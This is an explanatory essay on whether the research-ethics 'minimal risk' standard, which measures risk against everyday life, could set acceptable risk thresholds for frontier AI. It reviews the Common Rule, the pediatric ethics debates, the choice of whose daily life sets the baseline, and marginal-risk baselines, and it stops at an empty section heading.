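# Can the Risks of Everyday Life Set the Acceptable Level of Risk for Frontier AI?

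## The minimal risk standard and frontier AI risk thresholds

Under United States rules on research with human subjects, a study is classed as minimal risk if participants face no more risk than they would ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine medical or psychological examination. Institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that decide whether a study on people may go ahead, use this category to separate studies that need little scrutiny from those that need a lot. Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, raises a similar question about how much risk a developer may impose on everyone else. Everyday risk is an appealing benchmark because people already accept, or at least put up with, some chance of death and injury every day, and a system that added no more than that might seem hard to object to.

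### The definition and its origin

The Common Rule, the policy on human subjects that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with other federal departments and agencies, defines minimal risk. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), research is minimal risk when the "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" that researchers anticipate do not, taken by themselves, exceed "those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests". The comparison with daily life, called the daily-life standard, might carry over to AI, but the comparison with examinations has no obvious counterpart there. The latter covers procedures such as taking a little blood from a healthy person, which *351. Research Risks* (2026), the University of Nevada, Reno's policy for campus researchers, describes as no riskier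 in a study than at a check-up.

The wording goes back to *Research Involving Children* (1977), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. This federal advisory body also wrote the Belmont Report, which set out the principles behind the Common Rule. The Commission tied minimal risk to the daily lives and routine examinations of "healthy children". HHS (1981) issued a final rule in response, and its definition differs from the Commission's in two ways, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004). HHS added discomfort to harm, and it dropped the word "healthy" without indicating whose daily life an IRB should consider instead.

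Special rules for children followed in 1983, and fifteen other departments and agencies adopted the core policy in 1991. The policy then stayed virtually unchanged until a large revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). That revision did not change the definition of minimal risk. Another revision may follow, since HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists clearer terminology and more exemptions for low-risk research among the changes under consideration.

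In all this time, nobody attached a number to the standard. Levine, Genel and colleagues (2011), in *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, note that this was deliberate, because regulators meant each IRB to judge for itself what level of risk was acceptable. The standard is vague as a result, and the Institute of Medicine quotes the ethicist Loretta Kopelman's complaint that the daily-life comparison explains something obscure with something more obscure. Research ethics therefore has no ready-made figure for AI policy to adopt.

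### What a finding of minimal risk permits

The finding matters most for children, who cannot give legal consent. Under the HHS rules on research with children, a healthy child may take part in a study that offers the child no benefit if the IRB finds no more than minimal risk and the researchers arrange to seek the child's agreement and a parent's permission. Permission from one parent is usually enough.

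For research in general, a finding of minimal risk allows two shortcuts. The first is expedited review, in which the IRB chair or another experienced member can approve a study alone if it also falls into one of the eligible categories that HHS publishes. The second is a waiver of informed consent, which has other conditions, including that the IRB must find that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver and that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.

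Minimal risk is therefore different from acceptable risk. Adults who consent may take on much more than minimal risk. A study with risks well below those of everyday life can still fail review, for example because it is pointless. In every case, the IRB must find that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge.

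This has implications for AI, though HHS does not draw them. People exposed to the risks of a frontier AI system have mostly not agreed to them, so their closest counterparts in research law are subjects whose consent an IRB has waived. Even for those subjects, keeping risk within everyday levels is necessary to waive consent but not sufficient.

The rules call the narrow band above minimal risk a "minor increase over minimal risk". An IRB may approve a study in this band that offers the child no prospect of benefit only if the procedures are reasonably similar to what the children already go through in their medical, social or school lives, and the study is likely to yield knowledge of "vital importance" about a disorder or condition they have. Both parents must normally give permission. HHS neither defines "minor increase" nor quantifies minimal risk, so in practice people explain the term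 by example. A federal advisory committee whose estimates Levine and colleagues reproduce classed an ordinary blood draw and a hand X-ray as minimal risk, and a skin biopsy with topical pain relief or an MRI scan under sedation as a minor increase. An IRB cannot approve a study without prospect of benefit if the risk exceeds this band, or if the risk is within the band but the children are healthy. It can only refer the study to the Secretary of HHS, who consults a panel of experts and invites public comment.

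A case that Levine and colleagues describe shows how IRBs apply the rules on research risks to children. Researchers planned a national trial of oral insulin for children at high risk of type 1 diabetes. The coordinating center's IRB and thirteen others approved it, but another objected. It reasoned that the children were not ill, so perhaps they had no "condition" under the rules, and that if they did have one, the sugar load in the screening test might be dangerous. The local investigator appealed, partly by comparing the test to daily life. A child of 35 kilograms would have to swallow 61 grams of glucose, and a medium orange drink at McDonald's contained 64. The IRB relented six months after the first submission.

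### Why frontier AI needs an answer

The Institute of Medicine observes that researchers often cannot know that a study is free of risk, and that a "no risk" rule for studies that offer participants no direct benefit would stop much of the work that improves children's health. AI developers are in a similar position. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company necessarily accepts some risk whenever it starts a large training run or releases a model. Even if it never states a figure, it might, for example, be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help.

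At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Governments at the summit said they also intended to identify thresholds for severe risk. The commitments gave the companies a wide choice of what to measure, including a model's abilities, estimates of risk, and the safeguards in place.

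That choice has produced three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone will accept. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a stand-in for risk. It is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the ability to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A compute threshold is an even cruder stand-in, based on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

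The risks of everyday life can inform only the risk threshold, since everyday life offers no comparison for a compute threshold such as 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the most principled of the three types of threshold and the hardest to use, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If that is right, an everyday baseline would affect those decisions indirectly. It would help set the tolerable level of harm, and someone would then have to work out which capabilities push a model past that level.

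Part of the appeal of using everyday risks to set the acceptable level is that the figures come from outside the company. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will talk themselves into accepting whatever risk they find they have created, and for that reason they favor limits set in advance. A company cannot easily change the road death rate to justify a release, but it can still choose which everyday risk to cite and skew its estimate of the risk it creates.

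### The vocabulary of risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, called "magnitude" in the Common Rule. People who assess risk often neglect probability in favor of severity. According to the National Research Council's *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014), many IRBs focus more on how bad a harm would be than on how likely it is, and so rate studies as riskier than they are. Koessler and colleagues (2024) similarly argued that AI companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and neglected how probable that was.

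Two further terms concern who bears the harm. Individual risk is the probability that one given person is killed or harmed in a set period. Societal risk is the probability that a single event kills or harms many people. (Koessler and colleagues use "societal risks" more broadly, for any harm that falls on people outside the company.)

Suppose that a million people live on an island. A new kind of ladder gives each of them, independently, a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal fall each year. A new chemical plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an explosion that would kill them all. Both give each islander the same individual risk, one in a million per year, and both have an expected toll of one death per year. But with the ladders, three or fewer people die in about 98 years out of 100, and no single accident kills more than one. The plant will almost certainly never kill anybody,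 but if it explodes, everyone on the island will die. Its societal risk is therefore very different from that of the ladders. Engineers show this difference on an F/N diagram, which plots the frequency of accidents (F) against the number of people they kill (N).

The Common Rule was designed for risks like the ladder's. An IRB compares the harm that might come to a participant with the harm that might come to the same sort of person on an ordinary day, and by that comparison the ladder and the plant are equally risky. IRBs should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. This is sensible for a blood-pressure study, but for frontier AI it would exclude much of what people worry about, since the biological weapon in Koessler and colleagues' example results from somebody applying what the system can do.

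Finally, the baseline is the existing level of risk with which a new risk is compared, and marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to a chosen baseline. The new risk comes on top of the old one, so a person who takes on a new risk equal to the everyday level runs about twice the usual risk.

### Three uses of an everyday baseline

An everyday baseline can serve as a ceiling, so that any risk above it is forbidden or at least needs special permission. Research rules apply this kind of ceiling to healthy children in studies that don't benefit them. This use rests on the strong assumption that the mere fact that people live with a risk is a moral reason in favor of imposing another of the same size.

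A more modest use of everyday risks is calibration. They supply a scale, and a regulator picks a point on it for other reasons. For example, a government might decide that frontier AI should add no more than a hundredth of the risk of death that its citizens already face. The baseline does not explain why the fraction should be a hundredth rather than a tenth. The "minor increase" band is a rough calibration of this sort. Many industries do something similar when they set an upper limit that no activity may exceed and, below it, a zone in which operators must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Everyday risks may help to set the boundaries of this zone, but they are not the source of the duty to keep reducing risk.

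The third use is to communicate the size of a risk. Few people have an intuitive sense of how small a one-in-a-million risk is, and a comparison with a familiar danger can give them one without implying that the new risk is acceptable. In practice, that implication is hard to avoid. In the diabetes case, the comparison with an orange drink showed the IRB how much sugar 61 grams is, but it was also meant to win the appeal.

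Three criticisms apply to the everyday baseline. They were developed mostly for research and older technologies, so extending them to AI is largely inference. First, the baseline depends on whose daily life is measured, so the same AI system could pass by the standards of a dangerous place and fail by those of a safe one. Second, risks too small to concern any one person add up across people, activities and developers, so the total harm can be large even if every system stays within the limit. Third, IRBs applying the same standard to the same study reach different verdicts, and there is little reason to expect more agreement about AI systems, whose risks are far harder to estimate.

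## Philosophical arguments for treating ordinary risk as acceptable

The fact that someone lives with one risk does not obviously entitle others to impose another of the same size on them. For example, a woman who drives to work each morning has not given a stranger permission to expose her to that much risk again. Research ethicists have argued for decades about what could justify imposing the additional risk, nearly always with children in mind.

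### Why research on children has a ceiling

When competent adults join a study, their consent helps justify the risk, but young children cannot consent. Risks to children are hardest to justify without consent when they exceed whatever clinical benefit the child might get. Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, calls these "net" risks. For example, researchers often need a study to find the right dose of a new medicine before testing whether it works, and the children in that study typically get nothing that makes up for the risk.

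One response is to ban such research. German guidelines of 1931 prohibited any research that "in any way endangers the child". *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation* (Różyńska, 2025) recounts a 1970s debate over a ban between two theologians, Richard McCormick and Paul Ramsey. McCormick thought that parents could consent to a valuable study with "no discernible risk", because the child, as a social being with duties of justice, ought to want to take part. Ramsey defended a ban. He called experiments on children that had nothing to do with their own care "a sanitized form of barbarism", and denied that children have any such duty or that parents have any such authority.

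Ramsey lost the policy argument, largely because keeping children out of research left doctors without properly tested treatments for them. McCormick's limit was also relaxed. Robert Levine, who worked for the National Commission, recalled that the commissioners thought it virtually impossible for a study to have no discernible risk, so they settled on "minimal risk". The risks of daily life served as a workable substitute for zero risk.

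Charles Weijer quotes this recollection in a paper for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical and Policy Issues in Research Involving Human Participants* (2001). IRBs already weigh a study's risks against the knowledge it may produce, but Weijer explains that people who cannot consent also need a ceiling on risk, because otherwise an important enough research question could justify exposing them to any amount of it. The same worry applies to AI, where developers can describe benefits large enough to outweigh almost any risk.

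### Risk replacement

*In Loco Parentis* (Freedman, Fuks and Weijer, 1993) defends using the risks of daily life as the ceiling for research risk. One of its arguments, which *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* (Binik, 2017) examines at length, is that research risks replace ordinary ones. Whatever a child would otherwise be doing carries some risk, which she avoids while she is in the clinic. If the research risk is no greater than the risk it replaces, she is in no more danger than she would have been anyway.

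Suppose that an afternoon at the playground carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a broken bone, and an afternoon in the clinic carries the same chance of an equally bad injury. A child who spends the afternoon in the clinic instead is no worse off. This is a good answer to Ramsey, since it is hard to say that researchers have sacrificed a child to others' interests if they have not added to her risks.

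Binik objects that research risks can add to everyday risks instead of replacing them. If an experimental drug is still in a child's body when she leaves the clinic and gets on her bicycle, she faces the risks of the drug and of cycling at the same time. Freedman and colleagues seem to have seen this, since they wrote only that research risks are "to a degree substitutive". Binik concludes that replacement justifies the ceiling for procedures whose risks end when the procedure does, and that procedures with longer-lasting risks need another argument.

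The replacement argument also depends on the period of time used for comparison. A blood draw takes a few minutes, so it replaces a few minutes of play. Taken strictly, the argument would allow the blood draw only a few minutes' worth of ordinary risk, far less than a day's worth. The Common Rule does not specify which period an IRB should use.

### Social acceptance

The other argument in the 1993 paper is that society approves of everyday risks and does not merely tolerate them. The level of risk in daily life is, in the words Binik quotes, "deemed socially acceptable", so an IRB that holds a study to that level is applying a standard the community already endorses.

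Weijer describes how an IRB would use a standard of this kind. It would ask whether a research procedure is, or is sufficiently similar to, a risk that everyone knows, such as driving to work, crossing the street, exchanging information over the internet or having a blood test at the doctor's office. This requires no measurement, because the IRB is judging what category the procedure belongs in. It decides as a responsible parent would when a child wants to try something new. Freedman and colleagues thought that if people are unsure whether something belongs among the common risks of life, it almost certainly does not.

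An obvious objection is that many children face bullying or abuse every day, and nobody considers that acceptable. The usual response is to specify whose daily life sets the standard. Binik's *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children* proposes children who are "not unduly burdened", meaning roughly those whose lives go well.

That repair leaves a deeper problem, which Binik also raises. People mostly do not think about everyday risks, so running them is poor evidence that they have judged them acceptable. Even supporters of the standard describe it in these terms. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research* (2011), a paper on trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment, defines the risks of daily life as those that most people assume, "often unthinkingly". Even if people had judged these risks acceptable, their judgment could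 still be wrong.

### Binik's argument from meaningful lives

Binik tries to explain why people would be right to accept everyday risks. People could avoid most traffic accidents by staying at home, but they would have to give up work, friends and school. On this view, everyday risks are acceptable because they are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and the ability to pursue a meaningful life. Binik notes that doctors diagnose agoraphobia in people who cannot bring themselves to ride a bus or walk through a crowd, and recommend therapy. The diagnosis suggests that most people regard everyday risks as acceptable, although it does not show that they have good reasons to.

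The rival explanation is that people take these risks because they misjudge them. Psychologists have documented many such errors. In *The Ethics of Pediatric Research* (2010), which Binik quotes, Wendler argues that because so many factors distort our sense of risk, we should not attach moral weight to the level at which we start to worry. In his view, our relaxed attitude toward everyday danger "does not provide an ethical justification" for exposing children to as much danger in research, though the attitude may make psychological sense.

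Binik grants that people misjudge everyday risks but denies that this explains their behavior. Parents deciding whether to take a child to the grocery store consider whether they need groceries and whether the trip is a good use of time, without looking up accident statistics. Binik expects that most families would keep driving even if they learned that they had badly underestimated the danger, because they value what they are doing. More generally, Binik thinks that societies worry about some risks and ignore others partly because of the ways of life they cherish.

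The reply works against the claim that people accept everyday risks only in error, since people usually drop an error once somebody corrects it. But Binik offers no study of how families respond to accident statistics, and habit or necessity could also explain why people carry on after seeing them. A family with no shop within walking distance, for example, will keep driving whatever the statistics are. Binik also concedes that strong enough evidence about an activity could persuade people to reconsider it.

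Wendler also objects that children benefit from taking everyday risks, whereas the ceiling applies to risks that bring them no benefit. A child at the playground risks a fall but gets exercise and friends. Binik replies that daily life also includes risks that don't benefit the child. Parents take children along on work errands, and children help sort the recycling, with some chance of a cut, mostly for the sake of people in the future. Binik argues that medical research is also a valuable social cause, so it is acceptable for it to expose children to as much risk as these activities do.

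This answer makes the standard depend on the purpose of taking the risk. Binik accepts this and says that a purely numerical limit would be somewhat arbitrary. A parent who learns that recycling carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a cut may consider that figure when deciding whether a child should recycle, but cannot decide from the figure alone.

### Rival yardsticks

According to Binik, any standard for acceptable risk in research on children should cover children of all ages, fit common intuitions about how to treat them, and give a good reason for setting the limit where it does. There are three main alternatives to using the risks of daily life as the standard.

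In 2005, David Resnik proposed dropping daily life from the definition and relying on routine examinations. Doctors know what a check-up for a healthy child involves, so IRBs would have a fairly clear list to work from. Binik objects that a check-up is meant to benefit the child, so its risks are a poor guide to what a child may undergo for other people's benefit. Różyńska calls this the "ethical disanalogy objection" and considers it the strongest argument against using routine examinations or standard treatment as the comparison. The proposal may also permit very little. Wendler notes that the only invasive examination in one set of American guidelines for healthy children is a single heel prick at birth.

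Wendler proposed comparing research on children with charitable activities, such as collecting donations or visiting the sick. In both, a child takes a small risk to help strangers, with no guarantee that it will help. Binik finds the comparison apt but too narrow, because it leaves out valuable activities that are not charity, such as events that promote religious harmony. It also leaves out babies, who do not do charity work. Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, admits nobody under 16 to its construction sites and has no activities for children under five.

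Terrence Ackerman argued in a 1980 paper that research may expose children to as much risk as parents may appropriately impose for educational purposes, for example by having a child wash the dishes. Binik replies that if "appropriately" means anything short of legal abuse or neglect, the limit is far too high, and that if it means what good parents would do, there is no agreed answer. For example, James Mill had his son John Stuart learning Greek at three, and the son became a great philosopher, but only after a severe depression at twenty that he blamed on the training. Ackerman's standard is also hard to apply to babies, since parents do not give them a moral education.

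Różyńska prefers a standard that doesn't compare research risks with those of daily life. On her reading of the European rules, a study that offers participants no benefit poses minimal risk if the chance of serious or moderate harm is at most very low and researchers have adequately minimized the chance of small harms. This avoids having to explain why daily life matters, but somebody must decide what "very low" means. Różyńska deliberately leaves that to the committee, with a list of examples to help.

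### Whether the defenses carry over to frontier AI

These arguments concern medical research, so applying them to AI is extrapolation. The risk replacement argument applies least well. People still drive and catch the flu after a company releases a new model, so the model's risk adds to their everyday risks, like the risk from a drug that is still in a child's body when she gets on her bicycle.

Some new risks do replace old ones, as when a driverless car takes over from a human driver. But the risk that somebody will use a model to build a biological weapon doesn't replace any risk of ordinary life. A company might argue that its model will displace a rival's more dangerous one. That could be true, but the baseline would then be the rival's model rather than everyday risk.

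The argument from social acceptance is not much stronger. Some uses of AI might pass Weijer's test, since asking a chatbot to draft a letter is similar to exchanging information over the internet. The risk of an engineered pandemic would not pass, because however improbable a pandemic is, it is nothing like crossing the street. One could reasonably reply that probability and severity are what matter, and that familiarity is a poor guide to either, but this reply abandons the argument from acceptance. People have at most accepted particular activities, such as driving and crossing the street, not an annual probability of death that a developer may impose through some other activity.

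Binik's argument has the best chance of applying to frontier AI, because it allows for benefits to society as a whole. If frontier AI led to better medicine and less drudgery, a community might sensibly give up some safety for those benefits. Still, Binik defends everyday trade-offs that communities have worked out over a long time and can revise, as they did when they required seat belts. A few companies decide when to release a frontier model, and the rest of the community has had little chance to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

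Severity also matters. A catastrophe that killed most people would destroy the way of life that makes driving worthwhile, which a fatal car crash leaves intact. Some probability of such a catastrophe may still be low enough to accept, but we can't infer it from the risk people accept when they drive.

Another mismatch is that AI policymakers would want a number from everyday life, such as an annual risk of death that developers must not exceed. Weijer thinks the judgment is mainly qualitative, and Binik thinks numbers should not be its main guide. Two of the standard's most careful defenders therefore give little support to setting a numerical limit, the use that would matter most for AI.

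### Consent and benefit

The daily-life ceiling protects people, such as young children, who cannot consent to a risk and do not benefit from it. Most of the public has not consented to the risks of frontier AI either, but most adults could accept or refuse them if it were practical to ask everyone.

Adults may reasonably want to take more risk than a cautious parent would allow a child. An adult who would gladly accept more risk for faster medical progress therefore has reason to object to a risk limit designed for children. But that adult cannot accept the risk on behalf of the neighbors, and a pandemic would also endanger people who had refused it.

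Somebody therefore has to decide for the public, much as Freedman and colleagues have IRBs stand in for parents. An IRB can do this partly because it is separate from the researcher who wants to run the study. A developer that compares its model's risk with that of road deaths and declares it acceptable is like a researcher who approves his own study. A government or an independent regulator would be more like an IRB.

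When a procedure may directly benefit a child, an IRB can approve risks above those of everyday life only if the benefit justifies them and the balance of benefit to risk is at least as good as that of the alternatives. A developer who says that AI will greatly benefit the public is in effect asking for this demanding test. The benefit must go to the people who bear the risk, so a cure that arrives in ten years does not benefit somebody who dies in an AI-assisted attack next year. The alternatives would include releasing the model later, with stronger safeguards, or not at all.

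In research ethics, Weijer argues that IRBs should judge each procedure in a study separately, so that the benefits of a treatment cannot justify a dangerous and unnecessary test. By the same reasoning, a model's usefulness to programmers would not justify its ability to help with biological weapons if the developer could block that ability and keep the usefulness. Sometimes the developer cannot, because the knowledge of viruses that helps a vaccine designer may also help an attacker. The risk then cannot be separated from the benefits and limited to everyday levels, so somebody has to weigh the benefits of the whole system against its dangers.

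## Whose daily life sets the baseline

To compare a new risk with the risks of daily life, one has to choose whose daily life to use. A child in a quiet suburb faces very different risks from a child in a city under bombardment. Population relativity is this dependence of the baseline on whose daily life one measures. AI developers have a similar problem. They compare a new model's risk with the risk that already exists, but they differ over which existing risk to use.

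### The absolute and relative readings

On the absolute reading of the definition, minimal risk means the risk that healthy people face in safe surroundings, regardless of who is in the study. On the relative reading, it means the risk that participants face in their own lives, so the limit is higher for people whose lives are riskier.

Suppose a child in a safe town has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury each month, and a child in a war zone has a 1 in 100 chance. Researchers want to try a procedure that carries a 1 in 200 chance of serious injury and will not benefit either child. On the absolute reading, the procedure is fifty times too risky for both. On the relative reading, it is still too risky for the child in the town, but it counts as minimal risk for the child in the war zone because it is half the risk she already faces each month. The researchers could then take their study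 to the war zone because children there already live with more danger.

Binik also uses the example of a war zone and calls the result unjust. Loretta Kopelman pressed this criticism for years, including in a 2004 article on minimal risk as an international standard. Różyńska summarizes the argument as applying to both halves of the definition, since daily life is more dangerous for a child in a heavily polluted district and routine medical care is more dangerous for a child with cancer. The relative reading would therefore let researchers impose more risk on the children who are already most burdened. The Institute of Medicine, also drawing on Kopelman, adds that people in poor communities might be angry to learn that researchers could expose their children to more risk than better-off children.

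Under the absolute reading, the limit on risk is the same for all children, but children differ physically, so an IRB has to estimate the risk to the actual participants and compare that with the limit. An injection into a muscle is safe for most children but risky for a child with hemophilia, so it may exceed the limit only for that child. Similarly, Wendler argues that an IRB should not treat a few more blood draws as minimal risk because sick children who already give a lot of blood are used to them. The earlier draws may even make the new ones riskier by bringing the child closer to anemia. IRB chairs do not always seem to reason this way. In one survey, more of them put a lumbar puncture in the lower risk categories when the children were ill than when they were healthy.

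### What official bodies chose

When HHS dropped the word "healthy" from the definition in 1981, it also moved toward the relative reading. After public comments, it wrote in the preamble to its final rule that minimal risk meant the risks in the daily lives of "the subjects of the research". The National Research Council attributes much of the later confusion to the absence of this wording from the rule itself.

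The National Research Council tried to settle the matter in 2003 but could not reach agreement. A year later, the Institute of Medicine firmly endorsed the absolute reading. It recommended that IRBs judge minimal risk by the normal experiences of "average, healthy, normal children", with the same limit for children who are ill, poor or living with abusive parents. By 2014 the National Research Council saw a consensus against the relative reading and proposed adding "the general population" to the definition in the Common Rule. It also wanted official guidance to describe this population as healthy people living in safe environments. A rule on research with prisoners already refers to healthy persons, but the Council thought health alone was not enough, because a healthy person may live amid constant violence. HHS did not adopt the proposal, so the text still permits either reading.

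Bodies outside the United States have recognized the same danger. Wendler reports that South Africa's Medical Research Council limited the comparison to risks that people normally face "in a stable society". In its 2016 guidelines, which Różyńska quotes, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences warns committees not to let researchers expose people to greater risks merely because they are poor or have dangerous roads, for example.

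Even when healthy children are the baseline, an IRB can choose a strange comparison. The Institute of Medicine describes a study in which healthy children aged six to ten would spend a night in hospital, with two intravenous lines and several hours of infusions. The IRB approved it as minimal risk and mentioned in its minutes what a child might encounter "while playing in traffic". The study was later reclassified as a minor increase over minimal risk, which is a higher category.

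Counting only risks that society allows parents to take with their children might exclude such comparisons, but the Institute of Medicine was wary of that too. If a state permitted spanking in schools and most of its voters approved, researchers could describe an experiment that involved hitting children as minimal risk.

Both American bodies do let the limit vary with age, because something safe for an eight-year-old can be dangerous for an infant. This seems sensible in research, where a committee knows the ages of the children in a study, but it is awkward when a risk falls on people of every age.

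### The dispute over HIV vaccine trials

In 2011 a group of researchers defended a relative standard for an HIV vaccine trial among adolescents in South Africa. They argued that the usual objections to the relative reading were weaker than most commentators believed, at least when the extra risk in people's lives comes from their environment.

South Africa had recently hosted a large trial of this kind, Phambili, which ran at five sites in 2007. According to *Predictors of HVTN 503 MRK-AD5 HIV-1 gag/pol/nef Vaccine Induced Immune Responses*, it enrolled sexually active men and women aged 18 to 35 who did not have HIV. The vaccine produced an immune response, but an interim analysis did not find that it worked. Phambili enrolled no minors, so the dispute is about what risks a trial could expose minors to if it did enroll them.

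A limit based on life in safe places might block research that people in dangerous places need. Adolescents in a community with a lot of HIV, for example, have much to gain from a vaccine. Researchers also have a scientific reason to work with them, since they can only show that a vaccine prevents infection by testing it where infections are common. The defenders also required that the research be scientifically necessary in the host community, which rules out going to a dangerous place just for its laxer limit. They conceded, though, that researchers could conceivably use cost to choose between two communities that both qualified.

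Binik, Weijer and Sheehan (2011) replied in *Minimal Risk Remains an Open Question*. South African guidance was also unsettled. *Enrolling adolescents in HIV vaccine trials* describes four sets of South African ethical guidelines. Three allowed a minor increase over everyday risk in research without direct benefit if the knowledge justified it, and the fourth allowed no increase.

The strongest part of the case for a relative standard concerns benefit, but an IRB can account for benefit without raising the limit on risk. In Wendler's procedure, the IRB first compares each research treatment with the alternatives available to the children in the study. An experimental drug may therefore be a good option in a country where children would otherwise get nothing, and a bad one where doctors can offer an effective treatment. The IRB then compares only the remaining net risks with those of average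 children's daily life, so local hardship can change what counts as a benefit but not how much net risk is acceptable.

### Children who are not unduly burdened

Binik and Weijer (2014) argue that neither the absolute nor the relative reading identifies one consistent group of children. The average child may have a minor illness, a healthy child may live beside a dangerous road, and a single trial may include both patients and healthy volunteers. Binik and Weijer would drop both labels and ask whether the comparison should be with healthy children or with the research subjects.

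In a separate paper that year, Binik rejected both of those groups in favor of children who are "not unduly burdened". In a later defense of the standard, Binik described such children as having a high degree of health, satisfaction of their biological needs, intellectually engaging activities, meaningful relationships, time to play, bodily integrity and happiness. Presumably a child with a mild, well-managed illness could qualify, while a healthy child who was lonely and badly bullied would not.

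A standard based on children whose lives are going well has an advantage over one based on health, because it makes sense to look at such lives when deciding which risks are acceptable for a child. But we need a theory of what makes a child's life go well before we can measure anything. An IRB can perhaps manage with a rough idea of a flourishing child. An AI regulator who wanted a numerical baseline would find this harder, because governments sort deaths by age, sex and place rather than by how good people's lives were.

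### A relative limit in European law

The relative reading can easily return, as it does in the European Union's regulation on clinical trials, which came into force in 2022. Under the regulation, a trial that offers no direct benefit to the children in it must pose only minimal risk "in comparison with the standard treatment of the minor's condition". Różyńska identifies three possible meanings of this requirement. If the standard treatment for a cancer carries a 1 in 100 chance of serious harm, the trial's risk might have to be similar to that, far below it, or at most slightly above it. On all three interpretations, a child whose standard treatment is dangerous gets less protection than a child whose standard treatment is safe.

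An official expert group accepted this consequence in 2017, when it advised that minimal risk depends on the participants' disease, health, past experience and standard treatment. Różyńska objects that this exploits sick children and that the comparison often makes no sense. For example, healthy volunteers have no standard treatment, and doctors in an international trial may treat the same disease differently in each country.

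Różyńska's alternative separates the risk a child already faces from the risk a trial may add. The research procedures may add only a minimal amount of risk, however dangerous the child's ordinary treatment is. AI developers also measure added risk, but some let the permitted amount depend on the dangers already present.

### Risks that cross borders

An IRB knows roughly who will take part in a study, but a company that releases an AI model often cannot tell who will bear the risk. An engineered virus or malicious software can reach countries where the company has no customers.

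A rule could let an AI system add at most a hundredth of the risk of death that people already face each year. One could apply this rule to two imaginary countries with invented death rates, one rich and peaceful and the other poor and violent.

| Group | Existing risk of death per year | Risk the system may add per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-olds, rich country | 100 in a million | 1 in a million |
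| Ten-year-olds, poor country | 1,000 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Seventy-year-olds, rich country | 20,000 in a million | 200 in a million |
| Seventy-year-olds, poor country | 50,000 in a million | 500 in a million |

The rule is the same in every row, but the permitted risk varies by a factor of 500. The limit for children is ten times higher in the poor country than in the rich one, and within the rich country the limit for old people is two hundred times higher than for children. A company that wanted a generous limit could get one without falsifying anything, by citing the death rate for the whole population, which mostly reflects the deaths of old people.

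The absolute reading would shrink these differences, because it is based on the risks to healthy people in safe surroundings and so leaves out most deaths from illness and war. Differences between ages would remain, so a regulator would still have to choose an age. The Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council adjust for age to protect children from a limit designed for adults. By the same reasoning, a limit on a risk that children and adults share should be low enough for children.

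Now suppose the system's main danger is a pandemic that would threaten everyone equally. If each group in the table is entitled to its own limit, the system has to meet all four, which means meeting the strictest, 1 in a million. So even under the relative reading, the limit for a risk that nobody can confine is that of the safest group.

The two readings lead to different conclusions when a company can choose where the risk falls. It might, for example, launch a medical chatbot with weak safeguards in a country that has few doctors, and argue that people there face worse dangers every day. This case resembles the study in the war zone. Those people may well have more to gain from the chatbot, which is a good reason to compare it with the care they can otherwise get, but their high death rate is not in itself a reason to give them a less safe product.

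### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

When developers measure marginal risk, their baseline is usually an earlier or alternative state of technology rather than anyone's daily life. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use: human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

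Measuring the added, or marginal, risk makes sense when AI worsens an existing danger. Criminals broke into computers long before language models existed, so it would be odd to count all of their attacks against a new model. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer marginal risk for dangers such as cyberattacks. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Nobody has good data on how likely a rare catastrophe is, but one can still usefully compare the situation with and without a model.

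*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to set a baseline for the risk of an attack. Analysts write a scenario for the attack and estimate each of its parameters for a world in which nobody uses language models, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice. They can then estimate how much the risk rises when attackers use the models.

Marginal risk has been especially important in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that releasing such a model adds very little risk if it can only do what cheap tools already do. It also cautions that a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm will follow, since people can later weaken a model's safety protections by training it further.

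Koessler and colleagues add that developers should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A percentage limit would also permit the most additional harm where there is already the most harm, which is the same problem shown in the table.

### How a moving baseline hides a rising total

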